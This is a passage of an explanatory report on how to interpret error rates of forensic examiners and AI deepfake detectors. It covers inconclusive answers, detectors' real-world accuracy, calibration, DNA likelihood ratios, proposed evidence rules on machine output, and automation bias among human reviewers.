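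The Justice Department first replied that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies. PCAST asked for them and considered more than 400 papers that 26 respondents had cited. The department then said it had nothing to add. In January 2021 the Justice Department objected on other grounds. It argued that examiners compare features visually rather than measuring them, so the rules of measurement science don't apply, and that no single error rate fits all laboratories, examiners or cases. The Innocence Project (2021), which works to free wrongly convicted people, rejected the argument about measurement in a letter to the department.

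The department is right that error rates vary. In the newest large fingerprint study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners gave 14,224 answers, and one examiner made most of the false matches. In the firearms study by Chumbley and colleagues, 13 of 173 examiners made almost half of all the errors. Error rates also vary with the quality of the prints. CSAFE (2025), a US research center for forensic statistics, reports on 373 fingerprints that software had sorted by quality. Examiners reached a wrong conclusion on 4.5% of the "good" prints and 16.7% of the "ugly" ones, so the choice of prints can change a test's error rate more than threefold.

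But this variation is a reason to test each laboratory and each kind of material rather than to do without error rates. It also makes a measured rate less certain than one would expect from the number of items tested. Chumbley and colleagues counted 20 false matches in 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns. If all examiners were equally prone to error, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 1.1%. The researchers allowed for differences between examiners and gave an interval of 0.3% to 1.4%. A machine's errors can cluster in the same way around particular generators or cameras, so testing it on a thousand fakes from three generators gives little evidence of its error rate on a fourth.

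Relying on volunteers also makes a profession's error rate harder to estimate. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) criticizes researchers who treat a sound design as enough to justify an error rate for a whole profession. Chumbley and colleagues recruited through professional mailing lists, and some volunteers dropped out when they saw how much work the study required. On the other hand, the researchers chose difficult ammunition and asked examiners to skip the usual check by a colleague, so errors could be rarer in casework than in the study.

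### What to do with "inconclusive"

Forensic examiners may also answer "inconclusive", and how researchers count those answers can change the error rate more than anything else in the study. Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs that come from different sources. They correctly rule out a match for 600, call 390 inconclusive and wrongly match 10. The error rate is 1% if researchers include the inconclusive answers but don't count them as errors (10 of 1,000), 1.6% if they leave them out (10 of 610), and 40% if they count them as errors (400 of 1,000).

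The real studies show the same spread. The table below gives the results on different-source pairs for Chumbley and colleagues' bullets, for the 2025 fingerprint study, and for *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), in which 228 examiners compared cartridge cases. For fingerprints, "no decision" includes prints that the examiner judged to be of no value.

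| Different-source pairs | Wrongly matched | No decision | Excluded | Errors among conclusive answers | Errors if "no decision" counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1.0% | 39.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% | 40% |
| Bullets | 0.7% | 65.5% | 33.8% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Cartridge cases | 0.6% | 35.9% | 63.6% | 0.9% | 36% |
| Fingerprints | 0.2% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 0.3% | 30% |

PCAST wanted to leave inconclusive answers out of error rates, which would let examiners choose which pairs count. Guyll and colleagues imagine a technique that correctly matches one same-source pair in 100 and calls the other 99 inconclusive. Its sensitivity would be 100% if the inconclusive answers were left out.

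Most studies include inconclusive answers in the total but don't count them as errors. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* objects that this treats them as correct. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answer a similar complaint about their own study of handwriting examiners. They say they don't count inconclusive answers as correct when calculating how often examiners are right. This is a fair defense of their accuracy figures but not of the error rate, because an inconclusive answer lowers that rate exactly as much as a correct one would.

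In 2020, Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich proposed counting an inconclusive as an error if the evidence was good enough for a decision, with an expert panel or the majority of examiners judging whether it was. Their concern was real, since examiners can use "inconclusive" to avoid deciding a hard comparison. But their remedy makes expert consensus the reference standard again. Guyll and colleagues point out that the panel may itself be wrong about the source, and could then count an examiner's correct match of two cartridge cases as an error.

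Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, offer the best way to handle inconclusive results. They count an inconclusive as neither correct nor incorrect, because it is not a claim about the source, and they ask researchers to publish a full table showing the share of matches, inconclusives and exclusions separately for same-source and different-source pairs. A method that always answered "inconclusive" would have an error rate of zero, but the table would show that it was useless.

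The full table also shows when an inconclusive answer is informative. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, examiners answered "inconclusive" for 35.9% of different-source pairs but only 6.5% of same-source pairs, so the answer was evidence in the suspect's favor. The strength of that evidence depended on the gun. The inconclusive rate for different-source pairs was about 3 times the rate for same-source pairs with one model and 56 times with the other.

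Buyers of detectors should ask for the same table, because software can also fail to give an answer. Chandra and colleagues excluded a file from a detector's score whenever the detector returned no prediction, for instance because it found a face in too few frames. This is PCAST's method of counting, and it has the same weakness.

### From the laboratory to the field

Media detectors, too, may be tested on items that don't resemble real cases. Chandra and colleagues ran nine open-source detectors on their 2024 collection and compared the results with those on the data each detector's developers had used. The average ROC-AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.55 for video, from nearly 1 to 0.51 for audio, and from 0.97 to 0.54 for images. Most of these detectors had lost nearly all their ability to tell real from fake. The best commercial products correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of recordings and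 82% of images.

These figures are now out of date. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned one of the open-source image detectors more carefully and raised its accuracy on the same collection from 63% to 81%. Newer detectors also do well on most older benchmarks, but their accuracy fell again when Yu and colleagues tested them in October 2026 on images that had circulated as evidence about real events. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50%.

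| Detector | Average on eight older benchmarks | WildAIGC-Bench | Fakes caught | Genuine photos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| OmniAID | 91.0% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |

All ten purpose-built visual detectors did worse here than their average on the older benchmarks. Their ROC-AUCs also fell by 7 to 45 percentage points, so changing the threshold would not have restored their performance. They caught only 28% of the fakes on average and flagged 12% of the genuine photographs. In the tests on phone video and on heavily processed images, by contrast, detectors had mostly failed by flagging genuine material, so a buyer can't assume that a detector will err in the same direction everywhere.

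General-purpose AI models did better. Gemini 3.8 Flash led with 79.2%, catching 60% of the fakes and flagging 1.6% of the photographs. Memorization may explain part of these models' advantage, since journalists had already publicly exposed many of the fakes, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure could affect the results. Even so, 37% of the fakes were each judged real by at least three quarters of the 24 systems they tested.

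Part of the loss comes from new generators, which may leave traces that a detector has not learned. Two of the video detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested were 21.3% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, the newer type of generator behind OpenAI's Sora. When the researchers retrained the detectors on part of the collection, which included such clips, the gap shrank to 5.4%.

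Genuine photographs change as well. *SSAFE* (2026) compares versions of a detector trained on different image collections, using test pictures that include photographs from recent smartphones. One version, trained on 50,000 images, caught every fake from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 but accepted only 29.7% of the real photographs as real. Another, trained on 10,000 carefully chosen images, caught 94.2% of those fakes and accepted 98.3% of the real photographs. A buyer who tested only on fakes would have chosen the first version without learning that it rejected most of the real photographs.

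JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and that detail contains many traces of AI generation. *TextRich* (2026) tests a detector called NPR on AI-made posters, screenshots and other images full of text. Blurring the images hardly affected the detector's performance, but shrinking them reduced it, and JPEG compression reduced it most. Social platforms routinely shrink and compress the pictures people upload.

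Measured error rates also depend on whether the test uses a whole post or only its picture. For 126 of their fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the post as they found it, with its text and buttons, and a crop showing only the picture. The visual detectors caught 5 percentage points more of these fakes in the cropped versions. One likely reason is that some detectors shrink the whole file to a small square, which leaves fewer pixels for the picture when the rest of the post is included. The general-purpose models caught 13 points fewer, because much of their success on whole posts had come from reading the labels and captions. Their detection rate fell by 45 points on the 12 posts where the crop had removed both a visible sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, but did not fall on the 35 where it had removed neither.

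Small edits were the hardest to detect. In one case someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to show that a fire hazard was gone, and no system both accepted the original and rejected the edit. In 17 of 20 such pairs, most systems accepted both pictures. A detector that looks for signs of generation across a whole image has little to find when nearly every pixel is from a camera.

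### Models that read the hospital

A test can also overstate a machine's accuracy if it contains unintended clues to the right answers. In GenImage, a widely used benchmark for image detectors, the real and generated pictures are compressed differently, so a detector could score well by recognizing the compression alone. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) therefore applies the same JPEG compression to all the generated images before testing. Researchers call relying on such clues shortcut learning, and it is a well-known danger in radiology.

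An X-ray carries many marks of the hospital it came from, such as the letters staff place in the corner, the trim of the edges and the shades of gray the scanner produces. Suppose developers pool 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. The first treats very ill patients, and 300 of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 20 at the second. A model that recognizes only the hospital, and gives every X-ray from the first one a higher score, reaches a ROC-AUC of 0.76 on the pooled images without having learned anything about lungs. Testing it on X-rays held back from the same pool doesn't reveal the problem, because the marks predict pneumonia there too.

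Testing the model at a third hospital reveals the shortcut. The marks it relies on are missing there or no longer go with the disease, so its ROC-AUC drops to 0.5. A real model usually learns some actual signs of disease along with the shortcut, so its ROC-AUC falls, but not all the way to 0.5. The developers can also look for the problem in their own data by calculating the ROC-AUC separately for each hospital. In this example it is 0.5 at both, because the model gives every X-ray from the same hospital the same score.

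A model's score may drop at a new site for reasons other than a shortcut, since the patients may be different or the doctors there may define the disease differently. A model can also keep a steady score while using a shortcut that works at many sites. Many hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to stand, so a model that recognizes portable images could do well at all of them. The models that recognized patients' race kept working on outside data, which suggests that they did not rely on the marks of any one hospital, but they could still have relied on practices that hospitals share. To find a shortcut of this kind, testers have to compare sick and healthy patients who share the suspected feature, for instance by using only X-rays from portable machines.

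Detectors of forged scans are especially vulnerable to this problem. If every genuine scan in the test comes from a hospital archive and every fake comes straight from a generator, the two groups will differ in file format, size and corner markings. A fairer test processes both groups with the same software, saves them in the same format, and includes genuine scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data.

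## Working out what one verdict shows

An error rate describes how a machine does on many items. Someone with one flagged picture wants to know how likely that picture is to be fake, which also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the items that reach the machine. Bayes' rule combines the error rate and the base rate to give that probability.

### From an error rate to a probability

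The image detector in the Florida experiment caught 97% of fake faces and wrongly flagged 3% of genuine ones. Suppose a newsroom runs a detector with these error rates on 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are fake. It flags 97 fakes and 297 of the 9,900 genuine pictures, so only 97 of its 394 flags, about 25%, are correct. If 5,000 of the pictures were fake, it would flag 4,850 fakes and 150 genuine pictures, and 97% of its flags would be correct.

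The general rule takes a few lines to derive. Let $F$ mean that an item is fake, $G$ that it is genuine, and $R$ that the machine returns a particular result. The probability that an item is fake and also gets result $R$ can be written in two ways, and so can the probability for a genuine item:

$$P(R)\,P(F \mid R) = P(F)\,P(R \mid F), \qquad P(R)\,P(G \mid R) = P(G)\,P(R \mid G).$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $P(R)$ and leaves

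$$\frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(G \mid R)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(R \mid G)}.$$

The odds of a fake after the result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For a flag from this detector, the ratio is 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, which the flag raises to about 0.33 to 1. Odds of $o$ to 1 correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$, so the probability of a fake is now about 25%.

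| Share of fakes among all items | Share of fakes among flagged items | Share of fakes among passed items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 10% | 78% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.003% |

When 1% of pictures are fake, a flag still raises the probability that a picture is fake from 1% to about 25%. That justifies investigating the picture, but it is a poor reason to accuse the photographer.

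Readers rarely know the base rate, but they can sometimes estimate it from the machine's own output. If the machine catches a share $s$ of fakes, wrongly flags a share $f$ of genuine items and flags a share $q$ of everything it sees, the base rate is

$$b = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

If this detector flagged 5% of a platform's uploads, about 2.1% of the uploads would be fake, and 41% of the flags would be correct. When fakes are rare, these estimates are sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were 4% on the platform's uploads instead of 3%, the same 5% flag rate would mean that only 1.1% of uploads were fake and 21% of the flags were correct.

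Sometimes there is almost nothing to estimate from. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports on a survey of US federal judges in which 15 of 931 respondents said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. The survey counts challenges, so it can't show how many of the challenged items were fake or how many fakes went unchallenged. One of the judges mentioned a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. Brinsa found nothing in the public record to suggest that a forensic examination had exposed the fabrication.

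When the base rate is unknown, a reader can work out how high it would have to be for a flag to be reliable. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 32 raises the chance that an item is fake above 50% only if at least 3% of comparable items are fake. For the flag to be right 95% of the time, at least 37% of them must be. Readers who don't know the exact share may still be able to tell whether it is above or below those figures for their own material. For example, pictures that colleagues forward because they looked odd probably include a higher share of fakes than a random sample of uploads.

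The likelihood ratio also has to come from similar material. On images that Yu and colleagues gathered from online circulation, the detector PE-518 caught 22.8% of the fakes and flagged 1.7% of the genuine photographs. A flag had a ratio of about 13, which is still fairly strong evidence. But the detector passed 77.2% of the fakes and 98.3% of the genuine photographs, a ratio of 0.79, so a "genuine" verdict would lower the probability of a fake only from 50% to 44%.

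### When no watermark turns up

The same arithmetic applies when a watermark reader finds nothing. Suppose that half of all AI-made images come from generators that mark their output, and that the reader finds 95% of the marks. It will then find a mark in 47.5% of AI-made images and none in the other 52.5%. Genuine images have no mark, so nearly all give the result "not found". The likelihood ratio is about 0.525 / 1, so a 50% chance that an image is AI-made falls only to 0.525 / 1.525, or 34%.

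Even a reader that found every mark would barely lower the chance, to 33%, because half of the AI-made images never had one. Wider adoption would help much more. If 90% of AI-made images had marks, the same reader, which finds 95% of marks, would lower the chance to 13%.

Coverage also depends on who made the image. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark, so deliberate fakes are probably less likely to carry one than AI-made images in general. If only 10% of deliberate fakes carried a mark, "not found" would lower a 50% chance that an image is fake to only 48%.

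When SynthID.com finds no mark, it says only that the image is unlikely to come from a SynthID partner, which fits these numbers. If an image is equally likely to be a genuine photograph or to come from a generator that always adds the mark, a "not found" result has a ratio of 0.05 and lowers the chance that it came from the generator from 50% to 5%. The result is strong evidence that the image didn't come from that generator, but only weak evidence that it wasn't made by AI at all.

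Finding a mark is much more informative. If the reader wrongly reports a mark in one of every thousand unmarked images, the ratio for "found" is 0.475 / 0.001, or 475. Even if only 1% of all images are AI-made, 83% of those with a reported mark would be AI-made.

### Why "98% fake" may not mean 98%

Many detectors display a percentage instead of a plain verdict. If a detector is well calibrated, 98% of the items it scores at 98% are fake. Testers can check this by running the detector on items known to be real or fake, grouping them by score, and counting the fakes in each group. If 850 of 1,000 items scored near 98% are fake, the detector is overconfident, and a score of "98%" means an 85% chance that the item is fake, for material like the test set.

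The percentage is often the detector's internal score $s$ converted to a number between 0 and 1, commonly with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Training rewards the model for pushing fakes toward 1 and genuine items toward 0, and a large network can keep pushing its training examples toward these extremes after it has stopped getting better at new ones. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that many image classifiers of the time were overconfident for reasons of this kind, and that dividing the scores by a single constant, chosen on held-out examples, removed much of the problem. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which items score highest, so a detector can rank items well and still display misleading percentages.

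Even a perfectly calibrated percentage depends on the share of fakes in the calibration set. Suppose a score of "98% likely to be fake" is correct on a test set where half the items are fake. The odds before the result were even, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 98 / 2, or 49. On a platform where 1% of uploads are fake, the same score raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 49 to 99, which is a 33% probability that the item is fake. A vendor who publishes the share of fakes in the calibration set lets customers make this correction.

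A change in the material does more damage, because it changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose that of 50 calibration items scored at 98%, 49 were fake and one was genuine. Then a social platform starts compressing pictures more heavily, and an equally large and balanced sample puts 25 fakes and 10 genuine pictures at that score. Only 71% of the pictures at that score are now fake, but the detector still displays 98%. No formula can correct this without new known-answer items that have gone through the same compression. Users may also be unable to spot the errors from the displayed confidence, since the detectors that Postiglione and colleagues ran on phone video were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

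A detector's calibration results should include the date of the test and a description of the material used, and the test should be repeated when a new generator, camera or compression method becomes common.

### How DNA software reports the strength of evidence

Forensic scientists can report evidence without including the base rate. A DNA analyst typically gives only the likelihood ratio, for instance that the results are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. The court weighs the other evidence to judge how likely the suspect was to be the source before the test. If a million people could equally well have left the sample and nothing else points to the suspect, a ratio of a million brings the odds that the suspect was the source only to about even. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the ratio itself as those odds.

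The ratio is hardest to calculate when a sample mixes DNA from several people. A laboratory examines about 20 locations in the genome where people carry different variants, and the instrument shows each variant in the sample as a peak. With a tiny sample, some variants produce no peak and some peaks are noise. Nobody can reliably tell by looking which peaks belong to whom. Software therefore considers the possible combinations of contributors' variants, calculates how well each would explain the peaks, and adds up the results. It does this once assuming that the suspect contributed and once assuming that an unknown person did instead.

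William Thompson's *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023) describes a US federal criminal case in which two widely used programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analyzed the same DNA sample. Both results favored the hypothesis that the person in question had not contributed to the sample. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, and TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison. On a verbal scale that many US laboratories use, 24 is "limited support" and anything above a million is "very strong support".

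This can happen without a coding error in either program. Thompson went through the results location by location and traced the gap to differences in the programs' modeling, including the height below which a peak counts as noise and the estimated share of DNA from each contributor. He also criticized an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some locations.

A simplified example shows how such choices compound. Suppose that at each of ten locations, a variant that the suspect carries is missing from the sample. If he did not contribute DNA, the probability of its absence can be treated as 1. If he did, the variant must have failed to show up. One program puts the chance of that failure at 50%, perhaps because it estimates that he supplied very little of the DNA, and another puts it at 25%. Each location is then evidence against his having contributed, by a factor of 2 in the first program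 and 4 in the second. Over ten locations, these factors multiply to about 1,000 and about 1,000,000. A specialist could find both failure rates reasonable.

A likelihood ratio has no reference standard, because the only underlying fact is whether the person contributed. But testers can check a program's ratios as a group. By definition, a result with a ratio of at least 1,000 is at least 1,000 times rarer among non-contributors than among contributors. So if the ratios are sound, no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio that high. A program that exceeds this limit on samples with known contributors overstates its evidence. Two programs can both pass this test and still disagree about one sample, because they may use different parts of the data. Checking ratios in the millions also takes millions of comparisons, usually with simulated profiles. Thompson recommends validating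 the programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence in the case.

A New York court faced a similar conflict in 2016, when Oral Hillary stood trial for the murder of a 12-year-old boy. TrueAllele's analysis of material from under the victim's fingernails was inconclusive, while STRmix's implicated Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not done its own validation of the program, and later acquitted him.

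### What courts ask of machine output

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already covers experts who rely on a machine. The party calling the expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. It is less clear how the rule treats a witness who has no expertise and only reports what the machine produced. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). A police officer who testifies that a website found a watermark would be in much the same position.

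Another rule, 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". But the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is, which is a lower standard than Rule 702's.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* quotes the first version, which applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert but exempted basic scientific instruments. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and Furman describes the response as mixed.

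The rule is not in force. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance it, revised the text and postponed further discussion until the fall, when it wanted to hear from technology experts. The revised version would need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

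Opponents argue that the rule is unnecessary. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers it redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. They do when an expert testifies, but not in the case of the officer and the website. In a hearing packet from the U.S. Courts (2026), one witness states that he or she searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. That search would not have covered older kinds of AI, such as facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

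Others support the goal but object to the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argues in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony, not less. Its comment letter, WLF (2026), adds that the rule doesn't define "machine", so it could cover a computer printout. Some critics feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to use one. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this".

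The revised text meets several of these objections. It covers only "artificial intelligence", which it defines. The party must notify the other side and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead close the gap by treating statements by AI as hearsay, according to his article's abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, and his proposal would extend that rule to what an AI told them, though courts could still admit some AI statements. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, since its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin's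 approach would stop the officer from simply repeating the website's result. It is less clear how it would help a judge decide whether a particular detector is accurate enough.

It is hardest to work out what a verdict shows when nobody can explain how the machine reached it. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* describes an earlier discussion in which Judge Richard Sullivan, a member of the committee, raised this problem. He said that a machine might be reliable even with no witness to explain how it learns, but that without one it could not go through the traditional "Daubert analysis", the reliability test that federal judges apply to expert methods.

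Under the committee's draft note, if nobody can explain the process, the court should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the machine was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The note also tells judges to consider whether testers validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system.

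This standard is sensible for authenticity verdicts because it accepts measured accuracy in place of an explanation. It could be hard to apply to watermark readers with secret decoders, which outsiders can't examine freely. A jury would also need more than a low error rate to interpret the result. Jurors who heard only that a detector wrongly flags 3% of genuine items could easily conclude, wrongly, that a flagged recording is 97% likely to be fake.

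The committee is also holding a second draft, Rule 901(c), in reserve for disputes about deepfakes. A party that calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely authentic than not. In May the committee saw no current need for the rule because so few judges had encountered such disputes.

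Under this draft, a detector's flag alone might not justify an inquiry. With a likelihood ratio of 32 and a base rate of 1%, a flagged item is still 75% likely to be genuine. The share of fakes may be far higher among recordings that litigants challenge, but nobody has measured it. Brinsa reports that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of other facts that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. People can check most of these without a detector, and each can raise or lower the odds that a recording is fake before anyone considers the detector's verdict.

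## Deciding what a human reviewer should do

Organizations often ask a person to confirm a machine's verdict before anyone acts on it. If that person can't perceive the signal behind the verdict, inspecting the item again adds little or nothing. But they may still be able to find information that the machine can't access.

### What a person adds without seeing the signal

In the newsroom from the earlier example, a flagged picture has about a 25% chance of being fake. Suppose an editor studies it closely and is only as good at telling real from fake as the Florida students were with still faces. Whatever the editor concludes, the chance of a fake stays within two percentage points of 25%.

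Suppose the editor instead asks the photographer for the camera's original file and the frames taken just before and after. If 90% of people with a genuine picture can supply these, and only 5% of people with a fake can, then receiving them lowers the chance of a fake to about 2%, while not receiving them raises it to about 76%. The 90% and 5% are invented, and a newsroom would have to estimate its own figures. The request works even if nobody there can see signs of AI generation.

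A reviewer can also notice when someone has used a tool on material it wasn't designed or tested for. If the vendor tested a detector only on files straight from a camera, its verdict on a screenshot of a compressed video deserves little weight, and the reviewer can say so without knowing whether the verdict is right. The same goes for a "not found" result from a watermark reader when the likely generator doesn't add that watermark.

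Somebody also has to decide what to do next, and that depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which no detector measures. If a flag is wrong, holding the picture back for an hour does a newsroom little harm, while publishing a fake could do it a lot.

### When overruling the machine helps

Reviewers usually have the power to overrule the machine as well. Suppose the machine is wrong on a share $m$ of items, and the reviewer reverses a share $c$ of its wrong verdicts and a share $d$ of its right ones. If the verdict is either "fake" or "genuine", the error rate after review is

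$$m(1-c) + (1-m)d,$$

which is lower than $m$ only if

$$\frac{c}{d} > \frac{1-m}{m}.$$

If the machine is wrong 3% of the time, the right-hand side is about 32, so the reviewer has to be about 32 times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one just to break even. A reviewer who can't tell the two apart has $c = d$, so each reversal adds errors on average, provided the machine is right more than half the time. If this reviewer never overrules the machine, the error rate stays the same and the organization has paid for a sign-off that doesn't reduce errors.

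The formula gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. An organization that mainly wants to avoid false accusations might accept a reviewer who overturns many correct "fake" verdicts in order to correct a few wrong ones. But it could probably get a similar result with less effort by raising the detector's threshold for a "fake" verdict.

### What radiologists do with wrong advice

Radiologists can see much of the evidence an AI uses to assess a mammogram, so they should be far better at catching its mistakes than someone reviewing an AI's verdict about an invisible watermark. Researchers have tested how well radiologists catch mistakes by deliberately giving them bad advice.

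*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

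| Radiologists | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Experience helped, particularly when the AI's rating was too high, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these images wrong.

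The size of the drop should be interpreted with some care. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how readers respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product they knew from daily work. The table also compares only good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done on the same 12 images with no advice.

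*Automation bias in action*, a newer experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, makes that comparison. It tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the British breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first worked alone, then six weeks later used a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas and scores them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, which appeared in July 2026. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time.

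False alarms had the opposite effect. On healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the 10 readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did when the tool displayed scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Low scores may have reassured the readers. They may also have become less inclined to call women back by the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. The test had only 14 cancers that the AI missed, so the exact figures are uncertain.

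In other experiments, false alarms did mislead people. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans where an AI had marked harmless vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each percentage is based on 30 readings. Radiologists in a Milan study, summarized in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

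A warning doesn't seem to fix this. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing the system was unreliable. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help.

AI advice may still help radiologists overall. These experiments contain far more wrong advice than a good product would give, and RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a study in which AI support improved cancer detection. But an organization keeps a reviewer largely to catch the AI's mistakes, and on cancers that the AI misses, the reviewer may do worse than they would have without AI advice.

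### Why people with AI advice often trail the AI

Recchia and colleagues summarize a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments. The review found that humans and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the humans were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The overall loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately.

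Doctors show the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could consult it gained only a small part of its advantage.

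Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason in an experiment with professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, but seeing the patient's clinical history did. Compared with what Bayes' rule would recommend, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that, unless people can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

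Automation bias and giving the machine too little weight can easily occur together, because a reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad will follow some of the bad and reject some of the good.

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with two possible answers per question. Participants could consult a language model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of the four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before consulting the model to 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%.

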